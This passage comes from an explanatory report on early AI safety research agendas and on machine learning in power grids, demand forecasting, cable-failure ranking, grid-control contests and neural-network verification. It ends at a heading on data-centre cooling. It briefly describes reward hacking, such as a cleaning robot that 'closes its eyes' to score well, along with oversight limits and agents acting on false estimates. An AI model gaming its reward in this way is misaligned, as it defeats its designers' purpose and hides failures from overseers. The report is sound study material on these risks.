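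Two projects that dealt directly with silent failure also matter more than a count of named systems would suggest. Percy Liang of Stanford pointed out that learning algorithms assume conditions in use will resemble those in training, and that they often fail silently when conditions differ. A self-driving system, for example, might do well in most conditions but arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. Liang planned to train models for the worst case within a family of conditions and to make them learn the process behind the data. He also wanted to test whether a system's assumptions still held while it was running, and to trigger a fallback if they did not.

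Such a test is difficult because nobody knows the right answers while the system is running. The Future of Life Institute lists among the programme's results a 2016 paper by Jacob Steinhardt and Liang on estimating a model's errors without labelled data, using assumptions about independence. A simple case shows how this can work. Two classifiers answer yes or no, are equally accurate, and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability c, they agree with probability

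c² + (1 − c)².

Two binary classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree 82% of the time. If agreement later drops to 68%, an engineer can infer that their accuracy has fallen to 80% without knowing any of the correct answers, assuming that the classifiers are still right more often than wrong. But the method fails if the errors are not independent. Two models trained on the same records could make the same mistakes, as the separately written programs in John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment often did. The models would then keep agreeing while both got worse.

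Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), led the other project. It concerned "unknown unknowns", features of the world that a system's designers did not anticipate. Early AI research, he said, dealt with fully known worlds such as chess, and researchers in the 1980s began using probabilities for things they knew to be uncertain. His project was to develop systems that also behave cautiously when their models leave something out. Such a system would make sure its actions avoided unsafe outcomes before pursuing its goal, and would ask people for help when necessary. It would also monitor as many variables as possible, since an anomaly might show up in one that seemed irrelevant. Dietterich's summary doesn't mention cars, grids or hospitals, so it fails even the generous rule, but a demand-forecasting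 system would face this problem in a record freeze.

### Near-term risks and the White House workshop

In an article that October, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, argued that a system does not need to be particularly intelligent to be dangerous. An autonomous program in charge of a large part of the world's financial markets could do great harm if it lacked careful oversight and failsafes. Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. The two supported research on losing control of very intelligent machines, even if the risk was small and distant, but urged computer scientists to focus on five nearer risks in high-stakes decisions:

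- bugs in AI software, including bad behaviour in unforeseen situations;
- cyberattacks, for example by manipulating training data;
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine carries out a badly worded command literally;
- shared autonomy, in which control has to pass quickly between a person and a machine;
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

For shared autonomy, they had evidence from airline accidents, some of which involved misunderstandings as pilots took over from autopilots. They wrote that an operator who has not been paying very close attention will not know the situation in detail and may decide badly. A human fallback can therefore fail even when the machine hands over control as intended.

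In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Carnegie Mellon University held a public workshop in Pittsburgh on the safety and control of AI. The organisers' statement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016), listed vehicles, logistics, military systems, health care, financial services and smart cities as areas where AI was coming into use. It reported that many technical leaders believed a lack of confidence in AI's safety was now the main limit on its use. It gave the example of a self-driving car passing through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. This task becomes harder still if the car's software continues to learn or interacts with separately developed systems that are also learning.

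A technical meeting took place the day before, on 27 June. Its topics ranged from statistical models that can explain their results to safety engineering for systems that contain AI, according to CPS-VO's *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*. The speakers included Horvitz, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups.

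*Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) announced 17 technical experts for the public day. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) has four sessions, on applications and safety requirements, on algorithms and their intrinsic safety, on mathematical models and reasoning, and on systems and safety engineering. Most of the speakers came from universities, government agencies and software companies. Drew Bagnell of Uber and Brian Murray of the car-parts maker ZF represented the vehicle industry, but no listed speaker came from a power company, a hospital or a bank. The workshop brought AI researchers together with assurance specialists, but included few people who run infrastructure.

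### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The same month, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems that its six authors thought researchers could start testing immediately. The authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had received grants from the Future of Life Institute.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes an accident as a situation in which a system designed and deployed for a certain task produces results that are harmful and that its designer did not expect. The paper notes that this happens in almost any branch of engineering. Knight Capital's order router caused such an accident in 2012, although it did not use machine learning. Deliberate attacks do not count as accidents, so the paper leaves out security, which is one of the four research areas listed by Russell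 and colleagues.

The five problems fall into three groups by what goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective function. In scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically check it often. In safe exploration and distribution shift, the objective is correct, but the system does harm while learning or because its training data were inadequate. A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates all five, with examples from infrastructure added in some places.

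#### Side effects

A negative side effect is damage that an agent does while pursuing its goal because its objective function does not include that damage. A robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. One possible remedy is to penalise influence, so that the agent avoids positions from which it could do much damage. Amodei and colleagues consider measuring influence by empowerment, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions can convey to the future state of its surroundings. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of n outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ n bits.

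"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the electricity supply to show what is wrong with a penalty based on empowerment. An agent that can choose whether to press a button cutting power to a million houses has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. A heating controller that can hold one room at any of 1,024 distinguishable settings has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so its penalty would be ten times as large.

#### Reward hacking

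In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Amodei and colleagues give no example of this problem from infrastructure. Their main example from a deployed system is an algorithm that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which attracts more clicks, so brief popularity can turn into permanent dominance. They add that companies can find such feedback loops in testing, or replace the system after losing some revenue.

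The flash crash would have been a more serious example of relying on a misleading measure, because the selling program set its pace by trading volume. However, that program followed a fixed rule rather than maximizing a reward.

#### Scalable oversight

Some goals take too much work to check every time. A person might need hours to judge how well a robot has cleaned an office, so its training has to rely on signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues suggest experiments in which an agent sees its true reward in only 10% of its attempts. For the rest, it has to learn which of these signs predict the reward and when to trust them.

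The proposed experiments would start with simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, then move on to Atari games. Industrial control comes up only as a possible later experiment, in which a person might supply the few rewards directly.

#### Safe exploration

A reinforcement learner playing a video game loses a few points at worst through trial and error, but a robot helicopter can crash, and Amodei and colleagues warn that industrial control systems could cause serious trouble. Many common methods ignore this danger. One of them, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action a fixed fraction of the time. If that fraction is 1% and a plant controller makes one decision a second, it issues 864 random commands a day on average.

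The paper also gives the example of an agent running a power grid, where designers could hardly list and block every possible failure in advance. As alternatives, it describes having the agent learn about dangers in a simulator, explore freely only where even the worst action would do limited or reversible harm, or take only actions from which a trusted controller could recover. The agent could also ask for approval of risky actions, but there may be too many, or they may come too fast, for a person to review.

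#### Distribution shift

Amodei and colleagues want a model to perform well often in new conditions, and to detect when it is performing badly. Their two examples from infrastructure are an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly infers that a region is short of power, and a medical classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it.

One method they review gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new conditions. Suppose an electricity company has records for 3,000 days, of which 30, or 1%, were very cold, and expects 20% of days in the coming winter to be very cold. To estimate how well its forecasting model will do, the company gives each very cold day a weight of 0.20 / 0.01 = 20, and every other day a weight of 0.80 / 0.99 ≈ 0.81. A fifth of the estimate then depends on 30 days, which makes it unreliable. If the records contain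 no very cold days, the method cannot work.

The method also assumes that the same weather still leads to the same demand. This is false if many households have replaced gas boilers with electric heating since the company collected its data. Without new records of demand, the company cannot test the assumption. Amodei and colleagues consider this especially worrying for safety, because the method could fail silently.

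#### Three trends

Amodei and colleagues name three trends that make such problems more pressing. The first is the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system's actions affect the data it receives next. The second is the move to more complex agents and environments, where there are more things to damage and more ways to game a reward. The third is greater autonomy. They argue that a system that only makes recommendations can usually do only limited harm, but that a machine controlling an industrial process can do harm that people may be unable to correct or oversee.

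This puts the main boundary between advising and acting, the two highest levels of authority. That is a reasonable first approximation, but it underestimates the risk from systems at the lower levels. In the paper's own example of a confident misdiagnosis, the classifier need not act at all to do harm, because people rely on its output.

Within months, the White House discussed the paper's five problems in its October 2016 report on the future of AI, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies long-term risks from AI. The White House report concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, and that the best preparation was to deal with existing risks to safety, security and privacy while also investing in research on more capable systems.

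The AAAI had told the White House that AI needed its own discipline of safety engineering, which could draw on other branches of engineering. It also asked the government to consider whether some settings, such as high-speed trading, needed limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions.

### Dietterich's address on robustness

Infrastructure has a larger part in Dietterich's presidential address to the AAAI than in the other agendas. He gave it in February 2016, with partial support from his Future of Life Institute grant, and AI Magazine published it the following year. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI was not yet robust enough for five high-stakes applications that were already emerging:

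- Self-driving cars, whose vision systems sometimes make errors that no person would make.
- Robotic surgical assistants, which were moving towards almost complete automation of some tasks, such as laser eye surgery.
- Automated trading, which is too fast for people to check each trade. His evidence is Kirilenko and colleagues' study of the flash crash.
- Control of the power grid, where AI could help to combine wind and solar power with steadier sources, but where mistakes carry large risks.
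- Autonomous weapons, in which one flaw could be present in an entire robot force. Dietterich favoured a treaty to ban them.

These systems need to be robust to errors by their human operators, badly specified goals, cyberattack, errors in their models of the world, and things that the models leave out. Dietterich concentrates on the last two. Nobody can list every condition that an action depends on. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs a tailpipe with no potato in it. A more complete model would not necessarily be better. As a rough rule, a learned model's error rate is proportional to its complexity divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data.

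He then describes eight ideas. Four deal with uncertainties that the model includes: planning against an imaginary adversary with a limited budget, penalising complex models, giving extra weight to bad outcomes, and drawing conclusions that hold under a range of probabilities. The other four deal with what the model omits: detecting when the model fails, learning causes instead of correlations, combining several methods, and expanding the model. Two of the eight illustrate the uses and limits of such techniques for infrastructure.

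#### Planning for the worst tenth

Planning software usually maximises the average result, which can hide rare disasters. It can instead maximise the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is chosen in advance. Suppose a grid operator has two plans. The thrifty plan earns 100 on nine days out of ten but loses 200 on the tenth, when demand surges. The cautious plan pays for reserve power and earns 60 on ordinary days and 20 on surge days.

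| | Thrifty plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | 70 | 56 |
| Average of the worst tenth (α = 0.1) | −200 | 20 |
| Average if surges are twice as common | 40 | 52 |

The thrifty plan has the better average, but the cautious plan has the better conditional value at risk. The last row shows that if the operator has underestimated the frequency of surges by half, the cautious plan also has the better average.

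Dietterich reports a proof by Yinlam Chow and colleagues that makes this connection exact. In the proof, an adversary can multiply the probabilities in the planner's model, as long as the product of the multipliers along any sequence of events is at most η. The best plan against this adversary is also the plan with the best conditional value at risk for α = 1/η. With α = 0.1, the adversary can make a sequence up to ten times as likely. In the grid example, the adversary could turn a surge on one day in ten into a surge every day, and the thrifty plan's expected result would then be −200, the same as its conditional value at risk.

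A cautious plan gives up some of the best outcomes in exchange for this protection. The protection also covers only events that the model includes, because multiplying a probability of zero by ten still gives zero.

#### Noticing when the model does not apply

Dietterich's group had trained a vision system to identify insects in streams to monitor the health of the water. It could recognise 54 groups of insects and did well in tests. But real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, which the system was certain to misclassify because it had to assign every image to one of the 54 groups.

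The researchers tried having the system reject images when its confidence was low. It wrongly rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the new objects when the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal. They then tried a separate anomaly detector, which compares each input with the training data before passing it to the classifier. Using images of letters, they trained the detector on A and B and tested whether it flagged the other 24. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones.

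Error rates like these would make a detector hard to use in a control room. If 10 of every 1,000 readings were truly new, a detector with a 5% miss rate and a 50% false alarm rate would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 495 ordinary readings. Only about one alarm in 50 would be real, and operators might well start to ignore them. Results on letters do not predict results on grid data, but they show that this safeguard still needed much improvement in 2016.

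A change in inputs is easier to detect if the system can wait. It can then compare its latest k inputs with the k before them and look for a difference in the overall pattern, but this delays detection by k steps. A forecaster that runs once a day and compares blocks of 30 days could produce a month of bad forecasts before anyone finds out.

### Problems and their examples

Russell and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues, and Dietterich name 14 problems in total, with some overlap. They illustrate ten of these with an example from infrastructure, and eight of those examples involve cars or power grids. None of the ten examples describes an actual failure of a learned component.

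| Source | Problem | Example from infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Verification | Self-driving cars, as systems whose safety should be provable |
| Russell and colleagues | Validity | Rules for a self-driving car's decisions in critical situations |
| Russell and colleagues | Security | None; they cite bugs in general-purpose software |
| Russell and colleagues | Control | Passing control between an automated vehicle and a person |
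| Amodei and colleagues | Side effects | A button that cuts the power to a million houses |
| Amodei and colleagues | Reward hacking | None; they use online advertising |
| Amodei and colleagues | Scalable oversight | Industrial control, only as a suggested experiment |
| Amodei and colleagues | Safe exploration | An agent running a power grid |
| Amodei and colleagues | Distribution shift | An overloaded power grid; a confident misdiagnosis |
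| Dietterich | Errors by human operators | Robotic surgery |
| Dietterich | Badly specified goals | A self-driving car told to reach the airport as soon as possible |
| Dietterich | Cyberattack | Highway networks, power grids and financial markets |
| Dietterich | Errors in the model | None; he mentions robots that are uncertain of their position |
| Dietterich | Things the model leaves out | None; he uses the insect classifier |

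## Power grids: the imagined overload and what machine learning does there

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes, in a single sentence, an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently infers that a region is short of power. The agent in this scenario misjudges the state of the grid and has the authority to act on that judgment. Utilities had used machine learning for two decades by then, but mainly to forecast demand and to rank equipment by risk.

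### How a wrong estimate could overload a grid

A grid can store little electricity, so power stations must always produce as much as customers are using. If they produce too little, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops, and if they produce too much, the frequency rises. Automatic controls correct small differences within seconds, and operators schedule power stations in advance to keep the differences small.

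Current heats a power line, and a hot line stretches and sags towards the ground, so each line has a thermal limit on how much current it can carry. If a line stays overloaded for too long, protective equipment disconnects it. Its power immediately moves to the remaining lines and may overload them too. Operators cannot assign each line a share of the power, because the flow divides according to the electrical properties of the whole network.

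Operators therefore plan for the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. Under this rule, called N−1, a line can be too heavily loaded even when it is well below its own limit.

Suppose a region exports surplus power over three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW). Its power stations produce 150 MW more than its customers use. An agent wrongly infers that local demand has risen by 60 MW and raises the stations' output to match. Nobody there uses the extra power, so it flows out over the lines while automatic controls turn down power stations elsewhere.

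| | Exports (MW) | Load on each of three lines (MW) | Load on each of two lines if one fails (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 150 | 50 | 75 |
| After the error | 210 | 70 | 105 |

After the error, all three lines are still well within their limits, so no overload alarm sounds. But the grid can no longer survive the loss of a line. If one fails, the other two are overloaded, and if one of those disconnects, the last has to carry all 210 MW.

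This could happen only if the agent could change the output of power stations without approval and other checks failed. Control rooms routinely simulate the loss of each important element. Such a simulation would reveal the 105 MW overload if it used actual meter readings, but might miss it if it relied on the agent's own estimate. Protective equipment enforces a hard limit on each line, but disconnecting one line can overload the next.

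### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to tens of millions of people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. According to the joint US and Canadian investigation, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working that afternoon because of a programming bug. The operators did not know this, and took the absence of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. For more than an hour, high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected one after another. People at other organisations telephoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's screens did not show them. Each disconnected line put more load on the remaining ones, until the failure spread across the region within minutes.

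The alarm software did not use machine learning, but the blackout shows why silent failures are dangerous on a grid. The N−1 rule protects against one loss at a time. After each loss, operators must adjust the grid so that it can survive the next one, which they can only do if they know about the loss. A learned component that wrongly reported a normal state could use up the time operators have to adjust the grid in the same way.

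### Forecasting demand

Demand forecasters have the lowest of the four levels of authority. *An adaptive modular artificial neural network hourly load forecaster* describes a system that 20 US utilities had installed, several of them for live use. The system used separate groups of neural networks for weekly, daily and hourly patterns in demand. *ANNSTLF* (Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam, 1998) reports that 35 utilities in the United States and Canada were using the Artificial Neural Network Short-Term Load Forecaster (ANNSTLF) by 1998.

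A forecasting model doesn't switch anything on or off, but many decisions depend on its output. Transmission operators, which run the high-voltage network, use forecasts to decide how much generation and reserve capacity to contract. Kazmi and Tao point out in *How good are TSO load and renewable generation forecasts* that electricity producers and other companies also use the operators' forecasts as inputs to their own. One error can therefore affect many decisions that look independent.

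#### The lockdowns of spring 2020

Forecasting models learn how electricity demand depends on the weather, the calendar and recent consumption. The COVID-19 lockdowns changed that relationship within days. Offices and factories closed, people stayed at home, and weekday demand in France and Italy began to follow a daily pattern like Saturday's.

*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) reports that the California grid operator's average over-forecast rose from 1.28% in April 2019 to 5.39% in April 2020. By then Californians had been at home for about a month, and staff had already adjusted the forecasts by hand. EDF, France's main electricity supplier, relied on a type of statistical model whose error is normally about 1%. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst,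 de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that the error was around 5% in the first few weeks of lockdown, so experts had to correct the forecasts. PJM, which runs the grid in parts of the US Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, published a forecast that combined three neural networks with other methods. The forecast's average error rose to about 3%, as high as in its worst months of the previous five years.

The change varied by region. Chen and colleagues report that in Germany, an under-forecast of 3.51% in April 2019 became an over-forecast of 2.49% a year later. The error changed direction but became smaller. The comparisons for Germany and California used randomly selected days, so they are less precise than the decimals suggest.

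Forecasters in California and France, like the imagined agent, overestimated how much power customers would need. But they had no authority to act, and demand was low, so most lines had capacity to spare. In Europe, low demand instead caused high voltages, which tend to occur when long lines carry little power. Operators there temporarily disconnected several lines to bring the voltage down, according to CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers. Disconnecting lines leaves fewer routes for power if another line fails.

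#### Reserves for a 2% error

An under-forecast is more dangerous, because it can leave a grid short of power. Suppose an operator forecasts demand of 50,000 MW for the next evening and holds 2% of that, or 1,000 MW, in reserve for forecast errors. Demand then reaches 55,000 MW, 10% above the forecast. Even after using the whole reserve, the operator is 4,000 MW short. It can use reserves meant for breakdowns, but then the grid may not survive a breakdown. If the operator cannot find enough power, it has to cut off customers.

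A careful operator would hold a reserve larger than its typical forecast error. Suppose its daily forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%, and it holds a reserve of three standard deviations, or 6%. The table shows how often demand would exceed the forecast by more than 6% and by more than 10%, both in this case and if the standard deviation rose to 5%.

| Standard deviation of the error | More than 6% above forecast | More than 10% above forecast |
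|---|---|---|
| 2% | About once in two years | About once in 9,500 years |
| 5% | About once in 9 days | About once in 44 days |

An operator who trusted past errors would treat a 10% shortfall as practically impossible. After the shift, one would happen about eight times a year. The 6% reserve would be too small about once every nine days, even though the operator was still following the same rule.

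#### Correcting a forecaster while it runs

Obst and colleagues tried to repair the French model without building a new one. The model adds up separate effects, such as those of temperature, the time of year and the previous day's demand. They kept the shape of each effect but multiplied it by a factor that could change over time. After each observation, a Kalman filter adjusted the factors in proportion to the latest error.

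Suppose, in a version with a single factor, that the original model predicts 50,000 MW every day but demand has dropped to 45,000 MW. If the filter corrects half of the remaining error each day, the forecasts for the first three days are 50,000, 47,500 and 46,250 MW. A filter that corrected a larger share would catch up sooner but would also react more to random fluctuations on ordinary days.

In one version, the researchers gave the filter the start date of the lockdown so that it would temporarily learn much faster. They also used data from Italy, which had gone into lockdown a week earlier, to predict how French demand would change. These methods brought accuracy close to its pre-pandemic level. Chen and colleagues instead added Apple and Google data on people's movements, and in simulations their model outperformed conventional ones by more than a factor of three.

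Both approaches benefited from a change that everyone knew about. For less obvious changes, *Impact of COVID-19 lockdown in short-term load forecasting* (López, Valero and Senabre, 2025), a study of the Spanish grid, proposes a method that detects when a forecaster is out of control and then corrects its output. Demand forecasting is well suited to such monitoring because the true demand is known soon afterwards. An error may go unnoticed when the operator buys power for the next day, but it shows up sooner than errors in ranking, which can take years.

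### Ranking cables and possible outages

New York's power company, Con Edison, began working with Columbia University in 2004 to predict which parts of its grid would fail. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes the resulting models. The models mainly ranked more than 1,000 feeders, the large cables that distribute power from substations, so that the company could decide which to inspect and repair first. Each feeder has about 150 sections on average, and a scheduled replacement cost about $18,000 per section.

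The feeder model used around 300 features, including the age and type of cable, past failures and recent electrical disturbances. It learned what precedes a failure by comparing the state of feeders shortly before they failed with the current state of all feeders. Repairs, new equipment and the seasons kept changing the pattern of failures, so from July 2008 the system built a new model every four hours. That comes to about 2,190 models a year, too many for engineers to certify individually, as they do with conventional safety software.

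By 2008, more than 60% of failures occurred in the 15% of feeders that the system ranked as most at risk, up from less than 30% in 2005. Fewer than 1% occurred in the quarter ranked safest. The company could use that low figure to save money, but if it stopped maintaining those feeders because of their ranking, they might not stay safe.

Results were weaker for manholes, where worn insulation can cause fires and explosions. The researchers tested whether their ranking could predict such events in the Bronx in 2009. The top 10% of the ranking, or 2,721 manholes, included 8 of the 18 that had a serious event. That share, 44%, is over four times what chance would give, but with only 18 cases the true share could plausibly be from about 22% to 69%. Only about one in 340 of the manholes in the top 10% had a serious event that year.

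Old records created errors that a model's high score could hide. Con Edison's staff had typed the term "service box" in at least 38 ways. Some databases used different time zones, so the consequences of a failure seemed to come before it. Some models learned to recognise these consequences and made perfect predictions that were useless in practice. Testing models on events that happen after they make their predictions guards against this mistake.

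Rudin and colleagues also report that the grid became more reliable. In summer 2002, about one in five network-days (one local network on one day) passed without a feeder failure, and in summer 2009 about one in three did. The improvement does not show how much the ranking helped, because Con Edison carried out preventive maintenance throughout the period and the live system started only in 2008.

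A ranking can also help operators apply the N−1 rule. A grid with 186 lines has 186 possible single-line outages but 17,205 possible pairs. Operators review the grid every five minutes, and simulating every pair in that time would take about 57 simulations a second. *Anticipating contingengies in power grids using fast neural net screening* (2018) proposes using a neural network to quickly rank the possible outages by danger, then checking the top ones with a slower but accurate simulator. The simulator catches false alarms, but it misses any dangerous outage that the network ranks too low to be checked.

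### Agents that run a simulated grid

Learned components that are allowed to act on the grid have mostly been tested in simulation. The French transmission operator, RTE, created a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020). They ran every year from 2019 to 2023. The first used a small network with 14 connection points, or buses. Several teams built agents that could keep it running, and *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning gave the best results.

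The 2020 contest was much harder. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how each agent had to run a grid for a simulated week, making a decision every five minutes. It could change the output of power stations, which was expensive, or change how lines connected at substations, which was cheap. Reconnecting lines can relieve an overload by sending power along other routes, and there were more than 70,000 possible actions of this kind. The run ended if any customers lost power.

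The organisers scored agents on 24 different weeks. An agent received 0 for doing as well as one that did nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 20 more for reducing costs. An immediate blackout scored −100. The contest had two tracks:

- In the robustness track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won with an average score of 59.26. No agent completed 9 of the 24 weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high.
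- In the adaptability track, the share of renewable energy differed from that in the training data. The same team won with 51.06, and no agent completed 7 of the weeks.

All seven failures in the adaptability track occurred at renewable shares of 27% or 32%. The training data covered shares from 10% to 30%, so the 32% cases were slightly outside that range. Distribution shift cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also failed at 27%, within the range. More renewable energy may have made the grid harder to run.

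All of the top ten teams in both tracks simulated the effects of possible actions before choosing one. They also used fixed rules, such as doing nothing when no line was close to its limit. The second-best entry in the adaptability track used no reinforcement learning and instead ran simulations over a list of 200 suitable actions. Marot and colleagues concluded that these findings limit how much machine learning could have added.

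Training in a simulator solves part of the safe exploration problem, but the contest left out the central error in the 2016 scenario. Agents could see the complete state of the grid at every step, so they could not act on a false estimate that a region was short of power. Simulating an action before taking it is also a much better safeguard when the simulation starts from the true state, because a simulation that starts from a false estimate could wrongly show that the action causing the overload is safe.

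### From contests to control rooms

Marot and colleagues expected the technology to lead to assistants for human operators, not to a fully autonomous system. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) described research on this kind of real-time control as still in its infancy. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) continues the work on simulated grids. According to that paper, every later contest solution kept a rule from 2019 that the agent does nothing while line loading is below a threshold.

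The US national laboratories are working on faster analysis. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, reported in November that Argonne National Laboratory and others had developed an AI model for studying the many possible configurations of a grid. In demonstration projects, it performed calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, which could let operators examine many more combinations of failures. MeriTalk does not report the model's accuracy, and it describes a tool for analysis, not for controlling equipment.

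None of these studies attributes a real outage to a learned component. Obst and colleagues call the poor forecasts of 2020 costly and a threat to the network, but do not report that they caused a blackout. The lack of attributed outages is weak evidence of what would happen if a learned component ran a grid, because in practice these components had people, reserves and conventional software behind them. A learned component's contribution to an outage could also be hard to spot. For example, if a bad forecast left a grid short of reserves and a generator then failed, the generator would be the obvious cause.

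### Proving how wrong a network can be

Some researchers have tried to calculate a neural network's worst possible error before anyone relies on the network. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) does this for networks that compute how much each power station should produce. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest way to meet demand while keeping every generator and line within its limits. Operators have to solve it repeatedly, and a neural network can approximate the answer 100 or more times faster than a conventional solver.

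The researchers used a simplified version called DC optimal power flow, which has only linear equations. They generated 100,000 combinations of demand, with demand at each customer location between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and used a conventional solver to find the best answer for each. They trained networks with three layers of 50 neurons on 80% of these examples and tested them on the rest. On average, the networks' predictions of generator output were off by less than 1% of the generators' range. This average doesn't show how large the worst error was, or whether it would overload a line.

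#### Turning a network into a set of equations

Each neuron in these networks computes a number a from its inputs and outputs z = max(a, 0). It is therefore either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of a. Suppose a always lies between a negative lower bound L and a positive upper bound U. The neuron is then equivalent to four linear inequalities and a variable b that can only be 0 or 1:

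z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ U × b, z ≤ a − L × (1 − b).

If b = 0, the first and third inequalities force z to be 0. If b = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal a. The researchers wrote every neuron in the network this way so that standard optimisation software could search for the demand that makes the network break a limit by the largest amount.

A toy network with one neuron shows how this works. A town's demand d lies between 60 and 100 MW, and its cheap generator can produce at most 80 MW. The network tells that generator to produce

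g = d − 0.9 × max(d − 80, 0).

When the neuron is off, d is at most 80, so g = d never exceeds the limit. When it is on, g = 0.1d + 72, which reaches its maximum of 82 MW at d = 100. The worst possible violation is therefore 2 MW. A tester who tried only demands of 65, 75, 85 and 95 MW would have found a violation of at most 1.5 MW.

With 150 neurons there are 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, combinations of on and off. The software can rule out large groups of them at once, and the researchers made this easier by setting 80% of the network's weights to zero and calculating tight bounds for each neuron. The calculation took an average of about five minutes on a laptop.

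#### What the worst cases looked like

The table compares the largest violations among all 100,000 examples with the proven worst cases, for four of the seven test grids. The figures are averages over five trained networks.

| Test grid | Maximum total demand (MW) | Generator limit exceeded by: examples / proven worst case (MW) | Line limit exceeded by: examples / proven worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
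| 9 buses | 315 | 2.5 / 2.8 | 1.8 / 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 1,251 | 4.2 / 23.7 | 0 / 0 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 | 149.4 / 997.8 | 15.6 / 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 23,526 | 474.5 / 3,658.5 | 692.7 / 3,449.3 |

For the grid with 57 buses, the method proved that no demand in the permitted range could make the network overload a line. For the grid with 118 buses, it found that a line could exceed its limit by 511 MW, almost 33 times the largest violation in the examples. The worst generator violation on that grid was nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. The largest generator errors often occurred at the one generator whose output the network does not predict. That generator makes up the difference between demand and the other generators' production, so their errors accumulate there.

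Random examples miss these cases because the worst errors occur at the edges of the permitted range. The 118-bus grid has 99 customer locations. If their demands vary independently, the chance that all 99 lie within the tenth of their range nearest a particular extreme is 0.1⁹⁹. Optimisation adds to the difficulty because, as Dietterich had warned in his address, the best solution often lies right at a limit, where a model is most likely to be wrong.

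As a remedy, Venzke and colleagues propose training a network on a wider range of demand than it will handle in use. They trained networks on demands between 60% and 100% of the maximum, then restricted them to demands between 68% and 92%. With this restriction, the worst cases on three test grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size. In the toy example, the same restriction reduces the worst violation from 2 to 1.2 MW.

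#### Where the proof stops

A proven worst case may be too pessimistic, because it can combine maximum demand in one street with minimum demand in the next, which might never happen. Operators could exclude such combinations, but they would have to be sure that they were impossible. The proof also doesn't cover demand outside the permitted range, for example in a record freeze. And it uses the simplified linear equations, while real alternating-current grids follow nonlinear ones. The later *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) deals with the nonlinear equations.

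The most awkward assumption for a working grid is that the lines never change. The networks learn from one fixed layout, so the guarantee no longer applies when a line fails, which is when operators need it most. Covering the intact 118-bus grid and the loss of any one of its 186 lines would take 187 proofs. At about five minutes each, these would take about 15 hours on a laptop, not counting retraining the networks.

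## Data-centre cooling: a learning system given control of physical plant

Agents have run power grids mostly in simulators. In 2018 Google announced that a learned component was directly controlling real machinery in the cooling plants of several of its data centres. The component therefore had the highest of the four levels of authority. Data centres are part of the digital infrastructure that the European Union's directive covers, and they cannot run for long without cooling.

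Servers turn the electricity they use into heat. Fans blow cold air past them, the warmed air passes over coils of cold water, and the water carries the heat to a cooling plant. There, chillers, which are refrigerating machines, and towers that evaporate water release the heat outdoors. Cooling takes about 35% of a data centre's electricity, according to *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025).

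### From recommendations to control

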